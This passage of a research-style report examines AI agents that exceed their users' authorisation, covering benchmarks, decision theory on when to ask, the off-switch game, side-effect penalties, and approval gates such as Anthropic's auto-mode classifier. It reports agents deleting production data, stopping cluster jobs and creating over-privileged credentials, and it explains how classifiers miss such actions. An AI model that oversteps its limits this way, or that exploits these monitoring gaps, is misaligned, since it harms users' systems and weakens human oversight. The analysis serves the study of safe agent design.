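The other benchmarks also select their tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That holds only if the five tasks resemble cases in which an agent has already overstepped, and include similar pressure. Some of their tasks also contain planted instructions, which are a form of prompt injection rather than misunderstanding. These don't seem to have inflated the result, because in 87 matched pairs agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5 per cent)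 than under malicious instructions (17.6 per cent).

Cao and colleagues selected their tasks most directly for this behaviour. They had two models try each candidate task, for eight attempts in total, and normally kept it only if at least two attempts crossed the boundary. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of the 13 they tested, at 60.5 per cent. That may be partly because the selection favoured tasks on which it had crossed the boundary. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and do not claim to estimate how common the behaviour is in practice.

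The permitted route may also not always have worked. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged it feasible in only 70 per cent of them. But at least one model finished 86 per cent of the tasks Cao and colleagues analysed without crossing the boundary, so most of the oversteps were avoidable, though perhaps not all.

### Framework or model

These benchmarks are better suited to comparing agents on the same tasks. In OVEREAGER-GEN, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1 per cent of runs in the OpenHands framework and 27.7 per cent in the Claude Code framework. Changing the model within one framework moved the rate by at most 15.9 percentage points. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other frameworks did, so its low rate did not come from doing less.

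Qu and colleagues attribute the result to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. This seems inconsistent with their set-up, because they had switched confirmation off in OpenHands too. In one published run, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a file marked "do not delete" without asking. OpenHands was also not the safest on every type of task. In one repeat, it overstepped in 20.0 per cent of clean-up runs, compared with 8.0 per cent for Claude Code.

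*SNARE* also found that the framework matters. Qu and colleagues statistically analysed the average rates of 20 pairings, four frameworks with five models each. The framework explained 56.1 per cent of the variation and the model 20.8 per cent. The remaining 23.1 per cent came from particular combinations that did better or worse than the framework and model would separately suggest.

But the ranking of the frameworks changed completely. The table gives the rates for Sonnet 4.6, which appears in both studies.

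| Framework | OVEREAGER-GEN | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands had the lowest rate of overeager runs in the first study, at 4.5 per cent with GLM-4.6, but the highest in *SNARE*, at 57.2 per cent with the newer GLM-5.

Qu and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons why the rates rose: the broader scoring rule, and the sampling that favoured productive scenarios. They test neither, and they don't explain why GLM-5 in particular did so badly. The sampling is unlikely to explain a jump of 40 or 50 points, because it barely affected how often traps fired. The broader scoring rule is a better explanation because of how it treats files. If OpenHands tends to leave working files behind, the first study would have ignored them and the second would have counted every one. Nobody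 has reported whether it does. The researchers saved the records of all the runs, so they could check this explanation by rescoring the *SNARE* runs with the traps alone.

Until somebody does that, the 56.1 per cent figure deserves caution. Part of it may reflect how tidily a framework leaves a folder, and few users would consider an untidy folder a breach of authority. It is also unclear why Claude Code's rate fell, since a broader rule should have raised it. The reason may be that the studies configured its smaller helper models differently.

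Zhang and colleagues found that the framework made little difference to how often agents overstepped. Average rates for three frameworks, including OpenHands, ranged from 18.1 to 19.7 per cent, while those for four models ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 per cent. They gave every framework the same business tools and a simulated user who answered questions, which may have removed many of the usual differences between frameworks. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 per cent of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's.

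A company choosing an agent therefore can't rely on the model's or the framework's reputation for safety in other settings. It needs to test the combination of model and framework it plans to use, and score the results by which actions it would object to.

### Ability, effort and repetition

In Cao and colleagues' tests, the models that completed more tasks also crossed more boundaries. Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3 per cent of its runs and overstepped in 57.1 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick completed 26.9 per cent and overstepped in 2.9 per cent. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to overstep, so a low rate of overstepping is reassuring only if the agent also finishes its work.

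The same pattern appeared when agents had to plan all their steps before acting. The share of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B overstepped fell from 61 to 8 per cent. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that also completed the task fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

Model size alone does not explain the pattern. The largest Qwen model, with more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, overstepped less often (43.4 per cent against 60.5). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between how often agents completed tasks and how often they overstepped across 24 combinations of model, framework and reasoning effort. However, three of their four models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, so there was little variation in ability from which to detect a relation.

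When Zhang and colleagues ran each model with low and high reasoning effort, agents overstepped in 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. Extra reasoning helps only if the agent uses it to consider what the user agreed to, and an agent can just as well use it to find a way to finish the task. Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0 per cent, against 21.6 per cent where they did not), although the runs in which agents chose to ask may have differed in other ways.

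Oversteps also tend to recur on the same tasks. Cao and colleagues ran every task four times. When a task led one of the three models that overstepped most to do so at least once, that model overstepped in about 83 to 86 per cent of its attempts at the task. Most of these failures are therefore not random slips, and a company that runs its own routine tasks a few times in a test environment has a good chance of finding the ones that cause trouble.

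### What it would take to measure ordinary work

None of these studies estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work. That would require a random sample of the tasks people actually give their agents, a full record of what each agent did, and judges who know the systems well enough to tell what the user had agreed to. The companies that sell agents are in the best position to collect this data. They publish some tests, but Qu and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of its approval system cover only one agent, on cases that outsiders cannot examine.

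The worst failures would be hard to measure even with such a sample. If an agent destroyed something important in one task out of 10,000, a study of 500 tasks would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such loss. Rarity also makes the lowest rate in OVEREAGER-GEN uncertain, though to a lesser degree. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager once in 485 completed runs, or 0.2 per cent, but allowing for chance alone, the true rate on those tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.13 per cent.

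## When an agent should act and when it should ask

An agent that asked before every command would save its user very little work, but if it never asked, it would sooner or later destroy something important. Whether it should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much damage a mistake would do, and how much trouble it is to ask. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these factors by comparing the average result of each option.

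### The cloud bill in numbers

Suppose the furniture company's agent can delete a quiet server, leave it alone, or ask an engineer who knows what the server does. Let *p* be the chance that somebody still needs the server, *S* the saving from deleting it, *L* the loss from deleting it if somebody needs it, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent asks, it deletes the server only when the engineer says nobody needs it.

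| Option | Nobody needs the server | Somebody needs it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | *S* | −*L* | (1 − *p*)*S* − *pL* |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | *S* − *c* | −*c* | (1 − *p*)*S* − *c* |

Deleting beats leaving the server alone when (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *pL*. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *S* > *p*(*S* + *L*), or

*p* < *S*/(*S* + *L*)

Deleting and asking both include (1 − *p*)*S*, which cancels out when we compare them. Deleting therefore beats asking only when *pL* is less than *c*, or

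*p* < *c*/*L*

If nobody needs the server, the agent makes the saving whether or not it asks, so the second formula leaves the saving out. The only benefit of asking is avoiding the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that removing the server saves $4,800, a mistake costs $200,000, and a question takes $20 of the engineer's time. The first threshold is then about 2.3 per cent and the second is 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.

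An agent that is 99 per cent sure that nobody needs the server falls between the two. Deleting it is worth $2,752 on average, so an agent that considers only deleting or doing nothing will delete it. But asking is worth $4,732, because the agent spends $20 to avoid an average loss of $2,000.

Now suppose the agent stops the server but keeps its disks, so that an engineer can restart it within minutes. If *L* falls to $500 and the saving stays the same, the second threshold rises to 4 per cent. Stopping the server without asking is worth $4,747 and asking first is still worth $4,732, so the agent should go ahead. Because the agent is equally confident in both cases, a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 95 per cent sure" would have it act in both, even though it should ask before deleting the server.

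Small risks also add up. If the agent deletes 50 servers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Asking about each server first would cost $1,000 in total and avoid an average loss of $100,000.

So far the engineer has always been right. If a reviewer catches only a fraction *q* of the agent's mistakes, asking is worth (1 − *p*)*S* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* − *c*, and it beats deleting when

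*qpL* > *c*

If the reviewer catches half of all mistakes (an invented value for *q*), asking about a server with a 1 per cent risk costs $20 and still avoids $1,000 of loss on average. Asking would be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught only one mistake in 50.

But a weak reviewer's approval doesn't make a risky action safe. At a 10 per cent risk, asking the same reviewer and following the answer loses $5,700 on average, so the agent should leave the server alone. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the agent should ask. A company would have to measure *q* for its own reviewers before relying on their approval.

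### An email assistant from 1999

The comparison is much older than language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

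Horvitz assigns a value to each combination of the assistant's action and the user's intention. For example, opening a calendar scores higher if the user wanted it opened than if they didn't. If we plot the average value of acting and of not acting against the probability that the user wants the action, we get two straight lines, which cross at the threshold for acting. Asking adds a third line and usually creates two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

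For the deletion in the cloud example, those thresholds are *c*/*S* and 1 − *c*/*L*. The agent should leave the server alone if it is less than 0.4 per cent sure that nobody needs it, delete it if it is more than 99.99 per cent sure, and ask in between.

Horvitz recognized that an unwanted action bothers a user more when they are absorbed in something else, and LookOut could learn how long a user normally spent on a message before turning to the calendar. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, citing research in which the timing of an interruption affected the outcome of a task. The engineer's $20 might be about right on a quiet morning but far too low during an outage. An agent that isn't in a hurry could save its questions for a better time.

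Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the assistant is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week. An agent applies the same idea when it stops a server instead of deleting it.

LookOut could rely on rough probabilities because its mistakes only required the user to close a window. An agent with an administrator's credential needs much better estimates to justify acting without asking.

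### Teaching language models to weigh a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models calculate whether each question was worth asking before they asked it. The model lists what the user might mean, assigns a probability to each possibility, and simulates answers to a question. It then estimates how much those answers would improve its final choice, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

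One test mixed an animal-guessing game, worth 1 point, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. It compared a proposed method for deciding when to ask with simpler rules, including one that kept asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best simple rule was to ask until 90 per cent confident when the penalty per question was 0.01 points, but only until 50 per cent confident when it was 0.10. A developer who picks a confidence level in advance is therefore likely to pick the wrong one for some tasks.

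The full calculation beat every simple rule at the three lowest penalties for asking a question, but did worse than the best one at the two highest. With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, the model ended with −0.96 points and would have scored higher by asking nothing. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis, which was worth more, than for animals.

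An agent may not need to ask if the user can correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that considered this possibility when deciding whether to ask. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the agent relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions than the other methods in the comparison. The same reasoning favours stopping a server without asking, but it fails if the action destroys something before the user can object.

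In a simulated kitchen, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models handled this trade-off poorly, and they asked less as the researchers raised their reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra effort to improve their answers without checking whether they needed to ask. These experiments used simulated users, who don't tire of questions as an engineer might.

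### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to the person, *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person lets it proceed when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. The agent's options of deleting the server, leaving it alone or asking are the same, except that they don't involve a shutdown of the agent.

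If the person always judges correctly, waiting beats the robot's next-best option by

Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0)}

E means an average and Pr a probability. The first term is the average gain the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the average loss it would risk by acting. For the server with a 1 per cent risk, the terms are $4,752 and $2,000, so waiting is worth an extra $2,000. Waiting is free in the game, but asking costs $20 in the cloud example. Subtracting that cost leaves $1,980, the difference between asking and deleting in that example.

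Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad for the person. So an agent that wants to serve its user and knows it may have misunderstood them has its own reason to accept supervision. A robot that is certain about *U* gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks the person might choose badly, it does better by bypassing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

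People sometimes choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also show that waiting for the person's answer is never better than the robot's best alternative if that answer is unrelated to the value of the action. An engineer who approves every request without reading it gives answers of this kind, and *q* is zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

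Mistaken refusals also reduce the value of asking. In the cloud example with a 1 per cent risk, suppose the reviewer catches half the bad deletions. If the reviewer also refuses more than about a fifth of the good ones, the lost savings outweigh the benefit of asking.

The game leaves out sources of information other than the human. In practice, an agent can often look something up without interrupting anyone. For example, it might learn from the company's emergency plan whether a server is a standby. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worry that a robot could disable its off switch, find out more by itself and then decide what to do.

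The result also assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the user's benefit and keeps track of its uncertainty. It explains why such an agent would defer, but a developer still has to show that training has produced one.

### Penalties for side effects

Other research tries to limit damage without requiring the agent to work out what the user wants. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly may forget to mention the vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might break.

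*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general penalty for side effects. At each step the agent receives *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the task reward, *d* measures how much the agent has disrupted its surroundings, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot walks around a vase in its path but can still break eggs to make an omelette, since it can't make one otherwise.

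Their measure of disruption, relative reachability, compares the agent's present state *s*ₜ with a baseline state *s*′ₜ:

*d* = (1/|𝒮|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *x*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *x*), 0)

The sum covers every state *x* in the set 𝒮, and *R* measures how easily the agent can reach *x*. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. Breaking a hundred puts more states out of reach, so the penalty is larger. A penalty that only measured how hard it is to return to the baseline would be the same for one vase as for a hundred.

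Two of the baselines that Krakovna and colleagues tried led agents to interfere with others or undo their own work. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated restaurant took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, provided the agent also looks ahead to delayed effects, such as the loss of a standby server.

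Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action *a* in state *s* by

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing. They scale this penalty and subtract it from the reward. The other goals can be random. In their small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

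Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent has less reason to disable its off switch. Their full method avoided the side effect in all five test worlds, while the version of relative reachability they tested failed in two. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains can also hinder useful changes.

In the cloud account, either penalty would favour stopping a server over deleting it, even if the agent had no idea what the server did, because deletion rules out every future in which the server runs again. But the penalties would be the same for a forgotten test server and the one that handles returns unless somebody chose states or goals that reflected the difference. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states matter, which brings back part of the problem of finding out what the user wants. Computing relative reachability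 exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible in a tiny grid but not in a company's cloud account.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the approach more practical by accepting other ways of scoring an action and adjusting the penalty's weight as results come in. Setting that weight still involves a trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. In the cases designed as traps, penalising harm to that team reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. But agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by the same 7 percentage points.

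### When the agent's estimates are wrong

The threshold of 0.01 per cent is only useful if the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate, and agents tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77 per cent of the time and achieved it 22 per cent of the time. The training method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12. That gap is still too large for an agent deciding whether to delete the server, because it needs to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in 100.

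An agent would have to make about 30,000 similar decisions without a mistake before a company could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 0.01 per cent. Few companies will have such a record for deleting servers. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor reason to let it make an expensive, irreversible change without asking.

The agent may not know *L* either, but it often doesn't need an exact figure. If the risk of a mistake is 1 per cent, a question that costs $20 is worth asking when the mistake would cost more than $2,000. An agent that can't tell whether the loss would be $50,000 or $500,000 should therefore ask.

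The greater danger is that the agent thinks a mistake would do almost no harm. If the agent at PocketOS really did think the deletion would affect only staging, that belief made its estimates of *p* and *L* both far too low, and applying the formula would have led it to go ahead. Ji and colleagues' tests suggest that agents may not even take the possible loss into account.

Tools could supply some of the missing information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that can mark a tool as read-only or destructive in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. These labels are advisory, and a label on a delete command cannot show which customers depend on a particular server. An agent could sensibly assume by default that *L* is large until it has evidence that someone can undo the action.

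Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that judges all 50 servers by how busy they are will probably misjudge every standby among them. In an extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that its rule is wrong for all 50. The chance of any mistake falls from 39 to 1 per cent, but a mistake would cost $10 million. The average loss is still $100,000, but a company that could absorb one $200,000 mistake might not survive 50 at once. A shared cause also makes asking cheaper, because one $20 question about whether any of the quiet servers are standbys could cover the whole group.

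*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence that mistakes cluster on ambiguous tasks. It tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent on ambiguous tasks and averaged 8.4 per cent on the others. An agent that used the overall rate as its *p* would underestimate the risk of an ambiguous request.

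Clustering also affects *q* if the reviewer is another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree with each other when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A second model might therefore catch most mistakes in a general test but few of the first model's, because it would also mistake a quiet server for an unused one. An engineer who remembers setting up the standby has information that both models lack.

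## Approval by a person or by a second model

An approval gate holds an action until somebody allows it. The agent framework usually provides the gate. It runs harmless commands at once and holds the others for a person to review. If the person approves, the command runs. Otherwise the framework reports the refusal to the model, which tries something else or stops. Some frameworks now send the request to a second model instead of a person.

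### What a request should show

Suppose the furniture company's agent asks to delete a disk that the cloud provider identifies only by a string of letters and digits. The engineer can't tell from this whether the disk matters. A useful request would state the exact target ("the disk of the returns server, in production"), the effect ("customers will be unable to send goods back") and whether anyone can undo the deletion ("no backup exists").

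Where possible, the framework should take these facts from the provider's records, because the agent's own description would repeat any mistake behind the request.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval request in commercial products is a raw command on a single line, which informs the user least. Previews of file changes and written plans inform the user most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, including 31 in which the user had approved a request that did not make its effect clear. For example, a command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains.

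Software practitioners also want to know whether they can reverse an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make this clearer. Approvers need to know what the action will affect as well. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev would have had a much better chance of stopping the deletion if a request had listed the course platform's database among the things to be destroyed.

### Approval fatigue

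People who approve many routine requests pay less attention to each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests in Claude Code. This rate does not show whether users are paying attention, because an attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of the requests if that share were safe. Many users also avoid being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

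In an independent survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One described the requests as exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully checked the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that may be due to chance. Checking code and checking actions seem to be separate habits. A developer can read every line an agent has written without noticing that the agent deleted a database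 while writing it, because the deletion does not appear in the code.

Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Careless approval may lead developers to encounter more problems, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge makes developers careless. It suggests that warning people about agents is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

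Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. These developers may simply be more careful, but such previews also give a reviewer something specific to check.

### A test with 1,053 people

Surveys record what people say they do. To test behaviour directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

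The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, a model that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. If people had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The commands that got past the classifier were evidently hard for people to recognise too, so a tired human reviewer adds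 little after a good automatic one.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a week later it made auto mode the default for most individual subscribers. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth request, part of the decline could reflect who got that far rather than how tired they were. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

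More importantly, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them a poor match for misunderstandings. A person's one advantage over any classifier is knowing what they meant. The user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" knew whether that included the branches on the server. People don't need this knowledge to recognise a command that nobody would want, so the study may understate what they contribute when the danger lies in a misread request.

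For its second comparison, Anthropic took sessions of real work from May to June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. An action that the user had not explicitly requested caused production-level harm in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

These figures are observational, because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks every command by hand on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the work where production-level harm is possible, and they would look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good.

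Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production, although its testers missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. An engineer who switches to manual review for one important change sees few requests and knows that they matter, which is nearly the opposite of the testers' situation.

Under the earlier calculation for the cloud bill, asking a reviewer is worth the $20 cost even if the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent of mistakes.

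### How the classifier decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has allowed in advance through narrow permissions. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. Claude Code allows both tiers without consulting the classifier. The third is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

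The classifier then works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This reduces computation because the slow stage handles only the small share of actions that looked suspicious.

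The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, weakened security, use of credentials the agent went looking for, and attempts to skip a review. The model checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction to fix anything.

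The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by asserting that it owns a resource. Even a sincere agent will give a confident and plausible reason for deleting a server it has misjudged, and a classifier that read the reason might make the same mistake. Withholding tool output mainly protects against instructions planted in it.

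In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and the output. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Some of the missing output would help the classifier. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts directly. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the classifier now gets the current state of the project, which can show what would be lost.

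When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published error rates when it introduced auto mode. It measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

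| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this because a tool that wrongly stopped one action in twelve would be tiresome to use.

A miss rate of 17 per cent is about nine of the 52 actions. With such a small sample, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since it contains only overeager actions that somebody noticed.

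If dangerous actions are rare, the classifier will stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones, even with its low rate of false alarms. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, for example, it would stop about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. If Claude Code referred every block to the user, five out of six requests would be needless, and the user might start approving them by habit. This is a good reason to send the block back to the agent first, although doing so relies on the agent to respond sensibly.

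In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated a general request as consent to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

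A classifier that required explicit consent for every deletion would stop an agent from removing its own temporary files without approval. One possible compromise is to require consent only for irreversible actions that affect something the agent did not create.

The classifier has also prevented serious mistakes, including three that Anthropic describes from its own offices. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another, late in a long session, tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A third was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which would have created a far more powerful credential than anyone had requested.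 After being blocked, each agent found a safer way or asked the user.

These examples show that the gate can work, but a company chooses which successes to publish. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks in running and maintaining software. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which resources it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. They compared the system's decisions on 253 actions with the correct ones. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have stopped (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

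Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they made their prompts ambiguous on purpose. They tested auto mode in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. Across the three tests, auto mode missed 11 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, 17 per cent of real overeager actions and 81 per cent of actions that followed from vague requests. The tests differ in other ways too, but the miss rate rises as the decision depends less on spotting danger and more on working out what the user agreed to. A company whose staff give agents short, casual instructions should therefore not expect the 89 per cent catch rate from the tester study.

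### Running the command before approving it

A classifier that reads only commands has another limitation, because the same command can have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a program. The agent runs the project's standard clean-up command. In one project this deletes the temporary files, but in another it also deletes the source code and its history, because each project defines "clean" in its own configuration file.

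The CAPER system first runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report. A second model compares the report with the user's request. CAPER keeps the result if the second model approves; otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

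To test whether the report helps, Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that used the same request and command. Without the report, the approving model blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. With it, the model blocked only 1.0 per cent, and it stopped the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them, but 61.8 per cent of the safe twins were still blocked.

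The researchers also ran auto mode on 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER. The agent caused harm in 14.8 per cent of runs, compared with 10.0 per cent when CAPER replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, and 19.7 per cent with no approval at all, though in a different framework. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic sells. Only 174 of the tasks involve an agent's mistake on a reasonable request, while the others contain planted instructions or requests that were dangerous from the start.

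The method suits files on one computer better than cloud accounts. An isolated copy can't show what a cloud provider would do with a request to delete a volume, because the provider's systems are outside it. The agent at PocketOS sent such a request. CAPER would have reported an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the volume held the production database. The nearest equivalent for cloud resources is a preview such as Terraform's plan, which shows a reviewer who reads it what a command will create and destroy.

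### Where other developers put the gate

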